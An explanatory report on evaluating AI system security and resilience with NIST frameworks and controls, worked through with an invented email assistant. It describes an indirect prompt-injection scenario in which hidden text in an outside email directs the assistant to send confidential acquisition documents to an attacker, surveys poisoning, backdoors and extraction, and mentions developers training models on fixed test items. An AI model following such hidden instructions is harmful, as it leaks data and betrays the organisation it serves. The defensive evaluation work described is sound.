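# Evaluating the security and resilience of AI systems with existing risk assessment methods

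## What security and resilience mean for an AI system

A security evaluation establishes how an attacker could harm a system, how likely that is, and how much danger remains once the defences are in place. Organisations have evaluated ordinary software this way for decades, and many now want to use the same methods on AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the guidance for both kinds of system. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), its main document on AI, is voluntary and covers any machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 is still current.

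Existing risk assessment methods only partly cover the risks of AI systems. NIST's *AI Research* page about security and resilience, last updated in August 2026, describes some AI risks as common or even identical to those of other software, including the security of the underlying code and hardware. NIST also acknowledges there that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address several attacks specific to machine learning. To tell the familiar problems from the new ones, an evaluator first needs to know what "security" and "resilience" cover.

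### How NIST defines the two terms

NIST lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of NIST's framework, defines a secure system as one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections that prevent unauthorised access and use. These three properties are the traditional goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody alters the data or the system's behaviour without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it.

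Resilience covers more than attacks. Resilient systems can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use", or they can keep their functions and structure through such changes and degrade safely and gracefully when they must. A power cut at the company that hosts a model, for example, is an adverse event.

NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct". In the same passage, it gives a second, narrower description of resilience as a system's ability to return to normal after something unexpected goes wrong. Under this description, resilience is one part of security, which also includes ways to avoid attacks, protect against them, respond to them and recover from them. This works well enough for recovery from an attack, which belongs under both headings, but less well for a power cut, because protections against unauthorised access don't help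 with one.

Evaluators benefit from separating security and resilience more clearly. Security is the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack. Resilience is the system's ability to keep essential functions running during an attack or failure, degrade safely, and recover. When an attack succeeds, security has failed, and how far the damage spreads depends on resilience. The two also need different tests. A security test might count how often attacks succeed, while a resilience test might time how long staff take to notice a successful attack, stop it and restore the service. Under MEASURE 2.7, the framework's item on security and resilience, an organisation evaluates and documents both.

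The related term "robustness" causes confusion because it is used in two ways. NIST, following an international standard, defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and treats it as part of validity and reliability. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, that researchers who study attacks often use the same word for the ability to withstand them. A developer who calls a model "robust" may therefore mean only that it copes with typing errors and unfamiliar topics.

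### An assistant that reads and sends email

In this invented example, a company of 400 people has given its staff an email assistant, version 1.0. The assistant reads all of the roughly 3,000 outside emails the company receives each day. It can search 20,000 company documents, 500 of them confidential, and it can send emails without an employee's approval.

The assistant has four components. The company rents a large language model from an outside provider, and its own developers have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that define the model's job. A search tool fetches documents, and a mail tool sends messages. When an email arrives, the software joins its text to the system prompt and passes both to the model. The model requests documents that seem relevant, and the software adds them to the input. The model then writes a reply, which the mail tool sends. Fetching documents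 and adding them to the input before the model writes is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant is an agent because it acts through tools.

The main threat to the assistant is an email from outside. The message looks like a routine query from a supplier but contains text that a human reader would not see, perhaps white letters on a white background. The hidden text instructs the assistant to find the documents about a planned acquisition and send them to an address the attacker controls. If the assistant follows the instruction, the documents leave the company. The attack requires no stolen password or flaw in the mail server, and both tools work as designed.

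The company also has a resilience problem, whether or not there is an attacker. If the provider has an outage, or the security staff have to switch the assistant off quickly, someone still has to answer the mail.

### The parts of a risk assessment

The standard vocabulary for analysing such a threat comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-30, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). It predates today's language models, but its terms are general enough to apply to the assistant.

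| Part | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Whoever or whatever can set the harm in motion | A criminal or competitor outside the company |
| Threat event | The act or circumstance that could cause the harm | An email with hidden instructions reaches the assistant |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat source could exploit | The model may follow instructions that it finds in an email |
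| Likelihood | The chance, within a stated period, that the event occurs and does harm | The chance that such an email arrives within the year and that documents leave as a result |
| Impact | The size of the harm | The cost to the company, and to others, of disclosing the documents |

Risk combines likelihood and impact. The guide's threat sources include human error, equipment failures and disasters beyond the organisation's control, as well as hostile actors. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be due to an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Because the guide covers all of these, one assessment can serve both security and resilience.

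Likelihood has two components, and evaluators of AI systems easily run them together. An organisation first estimates how likely it is that someone will attempt the attack (for a hostile source, this depends on intent, capability and choice of target). It then estimates how likely the attempt is to cause harm. NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining the two, and many organisations use grades such as "low" and "high". Where both are probabilities, the combination is a product:

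overall likelihood = P(attempt within the period) × P(harm, given an attempt)

A laboratory test of the assistant can help estimate only the second term. Testers can't learn how many criminals will attempt an attack by sending the assistant malicious emails themselves.

The guide also describes predisposing conditions, which are circumstances that make harm more or less likely but are not themselves flaws. The three that matter for the assistant are that it reads mail from strangers, can access confidential documents, and can send messages outside the company. Without any one of them, the same weakness would carry much less risk. If the assistant could only draft replies for an employee to check, it would still misread the hidden instruction, but the documents would not leave the company unless the employee sent the reply.

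Attackers also respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. An adversary who notices a safeguard may wait, pick another target, put more resources into the attack or change the method. If a filter catches white text on a white background, for example, attackers may hide instructions somewhere else.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal and the stage at which the attack happens, among other things. Some attacks interfere with training, and others with a finished model in use.

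Evasion belongs to the second group. The attacker alters an input, often in a way a person would not notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, small changes to images caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In email, an attacker might reword a fraudulent message until a filter lets it through.

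Poisoning takes place during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen. Researchers described poisoning attacks on spam classifiers as early as 2008.

Extraction attacks steal information by querying the model. Model extraction recovers details of its architecture or parameters, and training data extraction recovers text or other material it learned from. A related attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a particular record was in the training data. The software supplies the assistant's confidential documents to the model at the time of use, not during training, so measures that protect training data do not protect them.

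In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces output its developers intended it to refuse. Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications combine untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the developer, in the model's input. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types in the untrusted text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in something the model will read later, and does not need to use the application.

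The email assistant faces this last kind of attack, which criminals already use elsewhere. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a threat to integrity and availability as well as privacy. An injected instruction could make the assistant leak documents, but it could also make it send customers false information or stop replying.

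NIST now gives more attention to agents in its own work. Its draft of the catalogue's next edition, released on 9 November (NIST, 2026), focuses on attacks on "agentic SI systems" and has a separate index for them. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's autumn 2026 documents use in place of "AI". The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

### Why a weakness in a model differs from a bug

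Injection attacks predate language models. In the 1990s attackers learned to type database commands into the name field of a web form, and carelessly written software would execute them. Programmers dependably prevented this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation inside them. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a model's input as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", which are the words and fragments of words that the model processes. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to treat the text between them as data. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and training gives the model only a tendency to treat the marked text as data.

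A language model's tendencies are hard to test. A programmer who finds an input that crashes a conventional program can usually repeat the crash and trace it to a line of code. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same malicious email may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Even with the randomness switched off, a small change in wording can change the outcome, and testers can't try every wording. They therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

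An attacker who can try many times may be likely to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who can see which ones fail will probably do better than this.

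Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer fixes a bug by changing the faulty lines, and colleagues can read the change and work out what else it might affect. A model has no faulty line to change because its behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters that training adjusts together. Retraining it to ignore one family of malicious emails may alter how it handles other inputs. Developers have to test the new version to find out whether it still follows the same malicious instruction in another language, or has started to ignore legitimate requests from customers.

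Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. They add that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a further proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for a move to continuous monitoring and updating.

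Patches to ordinary software also break things, and much of the email assistant is ordinary software. If the company adds a rule to the mail tool that blocks confidential documents from going to outside addresses, testers can check the rule as they would any other code. The rule would hold even if the model followed every malicious instruction it received. An evaluator who looks only at the model will miss the defences that are easiest to verify, as well as conventional flaws that an attacker may find easier to exploit.

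### What a coverage claim must state

A useful statement about an AI system's security is a dated coverage claim. It specifies which threats evaluators examined, which version of the system they tested, what methods they used, and what the results and limits were. If the company's IT department tells the board only that the assistant "has passed security testing", the board learns very little.

A label such as "Version 1.0" should specify the AI system's model release, its system prompt, its tools and their permissions, and the documents it can access. The provider may replace the model even when the company using the system changes nothing, and results for the old model may not hold for the new one. Threats should be described just as specifically. "Prompt injection" is too broad, but a tester can attempt "an outside email whose hidden instructions make the assistant send out confidential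 documents", and a reader can understand it.

The account of the method should state what the testers knew about the system, how many attempts they made, and whether they adjusted their attacks to the defences in place. In a white-box test, the testers have full knowledge of the system. In a black-box test, they have little or none and work through the normal interface. A test with a fixed list of old attacks gives much less confidence than one with adaptive attacks, which testers design or adjust using knowledge of the defence.

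Testers should report results as counts, because a bare "pass" can hide a very small test. If an attack had a true success rate of 10 per cent, 20 independent attempts would still produce no successes about one time in eight. If the claim covers resilience, testers should also report how long detection, containment and recovery took, and which functions kept working in the meantime.

The date matters because systems, threats and surroundings all change, which is why NIST describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time". Evaluators will be most tempted to leave out the limits. If they tested the assistant only in English, or took the provider's word that nobody had poisoned the training data, the claim has to include that. Otherwise, the board could mistake an untested threat for one that the assistant withstood.

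## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes results that an organisation should achieve and mostly leaves the methods to the organisation. Part 1 discusses risk and trustworthiness in general. Part 2 contains the Core, a set of 72 numbered outcomes grouped under four functions called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience, but an evaluator also needs several of the other outcomes.

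Organisations may apply every outcome in the Core or select the ones that suit their needs and resources. The Core's actions "do not constitute a checklist", according to the copy of the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

### The four functions applied to security

GOVERN covers responsibilities and rules. The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and decides who is responsible for their risks and how often to review them. GOVERN 6.2 also calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party AI system fails. For the company with the email assistant, this would be a plan for answering mail during an outage at the model provider.

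In MAP, the organisation describes the system and its surroundings, including the system's purpose and components, the harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. MEASURE covers testing and monitoring. In MANAGE, the organisation responds to the results by reducing, transferring (to an insurer, for instance), avoiding or accepting each risk, and documents the residual risk.

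Under MAP, the company should record that the assistant reads mail from strangers and can send confidential documents out of the company. Under MEASURE, it then tests how often a hidden instruction succeeds. Under MANAGE, someone decides whether the assistant may keep sending email without approval, and the company should already have chosen that person under GOVERN. NIST expects most organisations to start with GOVERN and MAP, and to return to all four functions as the system changes.

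### What MEASURE 2.7 requires

To meet MEASURE 2.7, an organisation must evaluate and document a system's security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function". A system that failed every security test could still satisfy this outcome if the organisation documented the failures. Whether to deploy such a system is a separate decision under MANAGE 1.1. MEASURE 2.6 is stricter about safety, because the organisation must demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the risk tolerance and that it can fail safely.

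MEASURE 2.7 covers only the security concerns that the team identified in the MAP stage. Before anyone tests the assistant, the company should have documented its intended uses and setting (MAP 1.1), its tasks (MAP 2.1), how people oversee its output (MAP 2.2 and 3.5), the risks of its third-party components (MAP 4.1), the controls on them (MAP 4.2) and the likelihood and size of each impact (MAP 5.1). This is a good basis for a security test, but none of MAP's outcomes mentions an attacker. A team could describe the assistant's purpose, users and benefits in detail without considering who might send it a malicious email, and the MEASURE 2.7 evaluation would then omit that threat too. To prevent this, an evaluator has to add a threat model to the MAP stage.

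NIST's Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework, suggests how to achieve each outcome. Its entry for this outcome, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces, begins with tests and metrics. The metrics include the rate of anomalous events, downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass", how long an attacker needs to get past a defence. Several of the actions involve red-teaming. Testers attack the system or put it under stress, see how it fails, and check whether it can return to normal. They also compare its performance with its developer's claims, and document the range of conditions they tried and the results.

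Beyond testing, the Playbook recommends countermeasures such as authentication and throttling (limiting how many requests a user can make in a given time). It advises organisations to check that third-party suppliers undergo security audits, and treats a supplier's failure to provide security information as a possible warning sign. It also recommends that organisations share attack patterns with incident databases and with others that run similar systems. For example, if the company found that a certain kind of hidden text fooled the assistant, it would tell other users of the same model.

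The Playbook's guidance on documentation is much weaker. Its five questions cover the risks that the organisation's plan addresses, its assessments of data security and privacy, its handling of data, its testing, and the explainability of third-party AI. The testing question covers "what testing, if any", the organisation has conducted to identify errors and limitations, so "none" would be a valid answer. An organisation could answer all five questions without stating what its testers knew or how many attacks they tried.

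NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, including information security. According to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, each table of suggested actions in the profile covers one outcome of the framework, and each action has an identifier and a list of the risks it addresses. An evaluator can therefore cite a specific action in a test plan.

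For MEASURE 2.7, the profile is more specific about attacks than the Playbook. It recommends red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction, among others, and against attempts to use the system to attack other systems. It also recommends verifying that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, has not weakened the system's safety and security controls, and measuring the rate at which the organisation carries out the recommendations from its security checks and incidents. Several actions concern establishing where content came from, which matters more for an image generator than for the email assistant. The profile covers prompt injection, the main threat to the assistant, but does not specify how many injections to attempt or what success rate would be acceptable.

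### What happens before and after the test

The company's testers can't measure some threats. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations are to start with the most significant risks and document those that they "will not – or cannot" measure. For example, the company can't inspect the provider's training data, so it has no good way to find out whether someone planted a backdoor in the model. NIST points out that a risk that can't be measured isn't necessarily high or low. The right entry for the backdoor is therefore "unknown", with a reason. If the spreadsheet offers only "low", "medium" and "high", someone will be tempted to enter "low".

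MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components in production, partly because, as NIST warns elsewhere in the framework, risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. Many IT departments already monitor whether a service is running, but this would not reveal a successful injection, because the assistant would be running normally when it sent the documents out. The company would also need to log which documents the search tool fetches, which email prompted each search and where the mail tool sends its messages.

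Four outcomes under MANAGE cover what to do when something goes wrong. MANAGE 2.3 requires procedures for responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk. This is realistic for a system whose attackers keep inventing new methods, and it means a response plan can't consist only of instructions for known attacks.

Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation must have mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions clearly meets that condition. The wording allows for partial measures. The company could disconnect the mail tool and leave the search tool running, so that employees could still look up documents and write replies themselves.

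MANAGE 4.1 requires the organisation to implement a monitoring plan after deployment, including mechanisms for user feedback, override, incident response, recovery and change management. Change management is especially important for the assistant because the provider can replace the model. Under MANAGE 4.3, the organisation communicates incidents and errors to the relevant AI actors, including affected communities. AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's lifecycle, such as its developers and operators. After a leak, the company would probably have to inform the model provider and the business partners named in the documents. The framework sets no deadline or format for such a notice.

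It is often unclear who should do what in an AI incident. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia discussed the problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report, listed areas for future work, including monitoring, evidence collection and how to divide responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. NIST also intends to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. In the meantime, the email company would do well to settle these responsibilities in its contract with the provider.

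A written procedure is only weak evidence for any of these outcomes. The company's documents may name the person who can switch the assistant off, but only an exercise will show whether that person can do it outside working hours. The Playbook's metrics on response times and downtime link back to MEASURE 2.7.

### What the framework leaves to the user

An evaluator who sets out to plan a test soon has to make choices on which the framework offers little or no help.

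| Choice | What the framework and Playbook provide |
|---|---|
| Strength of the attacker | No description of an attacker; the Playbook mentions "adversarial or stress conditions" |
| Test method | A suggestion to use red-teaming; MEASURE 2.3 calls for conditions similar to those of deployment |
| Number of attempts | No number, though results should come with "measures of uncertainty" |
| Pass threshold | No value; NIST leaves thresholds to human judgement and does not prescribe a risk tolerance |
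| Interval between tests | Before deployment and "regularly" in operation; under GOVERN 1.5, the organisation sets the frequency of its reviews |

Suppose two companies use the same assistant. An employee at the first copies five malicious emails from the internet, sends each once and sees no leak. The second hires specialists, who spend two weeks adapting their attacks to the assistant's defences and succeed repeatedly. Both companies can record that they have evaluated and documented security, and the first company's result looks better.

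NIST has good reasons for not fixing these values. AI systems vary so much that one threshold could hardly suit both an email assistant and a program that recommends films. Methods are also changing quickly, which is the reason NIST gave for keeping detailed test methods out of a proposed international standard on AI testing. When NIST announced its draft guide to automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices for evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST released the framework in January 2023, when few organisations had an AI system that could send email by itself, so a detailed security test from that month would now be badly out of date.

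Developers can also game fixed tests. If NIST published 50 malicious emails that every assistant had to resist, developers could train their models on those 50, and a reworded version might still work. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) connects this problem to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Marks, a governance and risk consultant, has seen organisations become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk.

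The objection to this flexibility is that it makes results hard to compare and lets organisations design their own tests. The people who want to deploy a system may also choose what kind of attacker to test it against, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as passing. NIST tries to counter this with MEASURE 1.3, which involves independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. However, the framework is voluntary, so an organisation that wants a lenient assessment can omit MEASURE 1.3.

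These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Even if organisations need different tests and scores, they can still disclose the ones they chose. NIST could let each organisation choose the number of attempts, for example, and ask it to state that number. MEASURE 2.1 already requires documentation of test sets, metrics and tools, but it mentions neither the assumed attacker nor the threshold. Until NIST adds them, evaluators will have to state both themselves, and they should choose the threshold before they see the results. They can describe the attacker using terms from the draft of NIST's attack catalogue, which NIST organises partly by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

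### Two entries for the email assistant

As a formality, the company's entry for MEASURE 2.7 might read as follows:

> The security team has evaluated the email assistant's security and resilience, including through red-teaming. The assistant meets company standards. Status: complete.

This matches the wording of the outcome almost exactly, and many managers would accept it, but they would learn no more from it than from "has passed security testing". The wording would be the same whether the team had spent an afternoon or a month on the work.

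A usable entry takes about a page. The one below records a small pilot test. Its results, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Email assistant 1.0, with the model release, system prompt, tools and permissions in use on 16 November 2026 |
| Threat | An outside email whose hidden instructions make the assistant send a confidential document to an outside address |
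| Assumed attacker | An outsider who can send email to the company, knows that it uses an AI assistant, and has not seen the system prompt |
| Method | The security team wrote 20 malicious emails in English and sent each of them five times to a copy of the assistant that held dummy documents |
| Threshold, set before the test | No document sent in 100 attempts |
| Result | The assistant sent a document in 4 of 100 attempts; 2 of the 20 emails accounted for all four |
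| Resilience | Not yet evaluated: nobody has timed how long staff take to notice a leak, switch the assistant off and resume the work by hand |
| Not covered | Other languages, attackers who adjust their emails to the defences, instructions in attachments, and backdoors in the provider's model |
| Decision needed | Whether the assistant may go on sending email without approval (head of IT) |
| Next test | Before any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions, and within three months in any case |

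The second entry is far more useful than the first, although it looks worse because it reports a failed test and an unfinished evaluation. The head of IT learns that an outsider with no inside knowledge can get documents out of the company, and can see at once which decision is due. A later team could repeat the test on version 1.1 and compare the counts. The entry also shows that the company has not yet satisfied MEASURE 2.7, because it has evaluated only security.

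NIST asks for measures of uncertainty, which here keep readers from relying on the single figure of 4 per cent. If the 100 attempts had been independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1 to 10 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because the team sent each email five times and the successes came from just two emails.

### The draft TEVV-Athlon framework

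A draft that NIST released in August 2026 may help organisations arrive at the second kind of entry. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for public comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the framework's general name for checking that an AI system works as it should.

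Marks names the four stages that the draft sets out. In "articulate and organize", the organisation states what it wants to find out. The email company, for example, might want to know whether it can safely let the assistant send messages without approval. In "define and construct", the organisation decides what to measure and builds the assessment, and in "apply and measure" it runs the tests. In "synthesize and interrogate", people interpret the results and work out what they can conclude about the original question.

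NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. One Event for the assistant could test security by having testers send it malicious emails, and another could test resilience through a drill in which staff have to notice and stop a leak. The draft also includes a worked example and practical guidance.

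The draft mainly adds an order of work to MEASURE. MEASURE lists 22 outcomes, and an organisation can work through them without asking what the results are for. Under the draft, the organisation starts with its objective and finishes by questioning the evidence. Like MEASURE, the draft doesn't specify attacker strength, sample size or threshold, because it contains no standard list of tests for every system to pass. An organisation that follows all four stages still has to choose these values itself, but it will have a stated objective to justify them.

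Marks proposes four questions to ask before relying on an evaluation: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. These questions are just as useful for suppliers' reports. The assistant's model provider might have excellent scores on a public test of prompt injection, but that test did not include this company's mail tool or its 500 confidential documents.

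### The framework's revision and NIST's new vocabulary

NIST is still revising version 1.0 of the framework, and its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists no successor. I.S. Partners, a compliance consultancy, also notes that NIST has not formally released a version 2.0. Some websites nevertheless describe version 2.0 as already published. Under its numbering system, NIST would call a minor revision 1.1 and change the first number only for a major one.

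The White House prompted part of the revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework. MEASURE 2.7 mentions none of these, but GOVERN 3 is about workforce diversity, and if NIST deletes or merges such items, the numbering of others could change. An organisation that cites the framework in its records should therefore write "AI RMF 1.0, MEASURE 2.7" rather than the item number alone.

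On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to its *Super intelligence* page, NIST is updating its communications to use the new term, "super intelligence" (SI), as directed. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities, but in NIST's usage even the email assistant is an SI system.

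The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, as Dickey explained the day after the signing in *AI by any other name?*. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. For evaluators, the main consequence is that related documents now appear under two names. For example, NIST released its draft guidance on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI as the Cyber AI Profile, but the project's page now calls it the Cyber SI Profile. Anyone searching for current guidance should try both terms, and cite documents by their NIST numbers where they have them.

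## Security controls, standards and legal duties that already apply

The AI Risk Management Framework sets outcomes, so an organisation has to find specific defences elsewhere. NIST's main collection is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for any kind of information system. Many of these controls protect the email assistant just as well as they protect a payroll database. An evaluator who can identify which controls do so has more time to test the rest.

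### How an organisation selects controls

SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision, sorts controls into families such as access control (AC), contingency planning (CP), and system and information integrity (SI). AC-6, for example, is least privilege, the rule that users and programs get only the access they need for their tasks. Many controls have optional enhancements, numbered in parentheses, as in AC-4(9). Many also have blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, that the organisation fills in with values such as how often it scans for vulnerabilities.

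No organisation needs the whole catalogue. US federal agencies generally choose controls from it by following NIST's Risk Management Framework, which predates its AI framework. The seven steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Agencies categorise a system by rating the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest rating determines which baseline, or starting set of controls, they take from a companion volume, SP 800-53B. They then tailor the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in the parameters, and record the result in a system security plan.

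A private company can do the same voluntarily. The company with the email assistant might rate it "moderate", because a leak of acquisition plans would seriously damage the business but not ruin it.

An overlay is a ready-made set of tailoring decisions for a particular technology or situation. It can add controls to a baseline, recommend parameter values, change a control's wording or explain how the control applies. Without one, every organisation that deploys an AI assistant must work out for itself what "least privilege" means for a language model.

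### NIST's planned overlays for AI systems

NIST began publishing plans for such overlays in August 2025 under the name COSAiS, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, records its change of name on 20 October 2026 and lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
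- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The email assistant falls under both the first and third overlays because it is a language model that acts through tools. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays, so they can apply both.

The company can't use either of them yet. The only overlay content on the project's page is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released in January for discussion at a workshop. NIST planned to issue full drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, but neither was listed on the page in October. NIST plans to leave the overlay for agents until last and aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

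The outline shows that NIST staff match the attacks in NIST's 2025 attack catalogue to controls in SP 800-53, identify the controls that an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailor controls to the use case. A table in the outline covers 11 sample controls. NIST plans to add explanation to all 11 and recommend a parameter value for one, vulnerability scanning, but does not plan to change the requirement itself in any of them. For least privilege, the added explanation extends the rule from users to "services, models, and pipelines".

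In these samples, the existing requirements still hold, and organisations mainly need help applying them. The overlay for AI agents may differ more from the SP 800-53 catalogue, because predictive AI is the simpler case and NIST has invited suggestions for controls that the catalogue lacks.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, for AI. The framework groups outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adds considerations for AI to these outcomes. It has three focus areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI in an organisation's own defences ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). "Secure" matters most for the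 assistant, but "Thwart" is also relevant because criminals can use AI to write malicious emails.

This document is also unfinished. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft and in November 2026 still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments".

Where the drafters found nothing specific to AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters found the phrase ambiguous and thought it could hide places where AI changes the risk, although it is often right. Encrypting a stored model, for example, is no different from encrypting any other stored file. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, proposes to replace the phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". NIST also prefers to drop the draft's priority ratings, since priorities differ between sectors and may soon be out of date.

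Under NIST's preferred definition, the new phrase would still mean that an organisation's existing security activities "are sufficient for AI systems". NIST also considered a definition that reminds organisations to check that their safeguards cover AI components, their integrations, and the channels through which they produce output and take action. That version would serve evaluators better, because the fact that the drafters identified no special consideration is weak evidence that, for example, a company's mail filter will work on text meant for a language model.

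### Which existing controls address AI threats

While NIST works on its overlays, evaluators can use *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The report lists threats to AI systems and matches each one to controls in SP 800-53. It divides a system into its environment (such as networks and storage), AI platform (the software), models and data, because the same control may require different measures in each. It also describes the residual risk for each threat and supplies interview questions for assessors.

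They find little new about some threats. Power supply attacks should leave little residual risk if the organisation plans properly for power cuts, and the residual risk from physical break-ins is the same as for other systems. Missing software updates are as much of a problem as in other systems, although an attacker who exploits one may also be able to alter a model.

The report identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. According to its table, 78 of them are in the moderate baseline, so the email company should already have most of them for its other systems. Another seven are only in the high baseline, and 15 are in no baseline.

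Several of these last 22 matter for the assistant. Penetration testing (CA-8), in which testers try to break into a system, and the requirement that a system fail in a known state (SC-24) are only in the high baseline. Human review of information flows (AC-4(9)) and records of a component's origin (SR-4) are not in any baseline. The company could therefore implement the entire moderate baseline without testing the assistant by attacking it. NIST proposes to include penetration testing in its outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which would add the missing test for organisations that adopt the overlay.

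### Five kinds of control in the email assistant

Ordinary access control works for the assistant if the company treats it as a user with its own permissions. The assistant can search 500 confidential documents, although few replies to outsiders should require them. The company could have the search tool exclude those documents whenever an outside email triggers the search. The tool would enforce this limit whatever the model did.

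The company's existing access checks probably won't achieve this alone. A conventional check tests whether an account may open a document, but every request here comes from the assistant's account, whether an employee or a stranger prompted it. The developers therefore have to pass the origin of each request to the search tool. Kressel and colleagues go further and recommend requiring human approval for all of an AI component's actions. With 3,000 emails a day, that would use up much of the time the assistant saves, so the company might require approval only for replies that draw on internal documents.

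Logging needs additions for a similar reason. SAFE-AI's sample answers call for logs of access to models and data to record the time, the identity of whoever gained access and the action taken. The assistant's logs could include all three and still be of little use after a leak, because the identity would always be "email assistant". The company should already be logging the email that prompted each search, but investigators would also need the text that the model received and the model release in use. These logs would contain confidential material, so the company would have to restrict access to them too.

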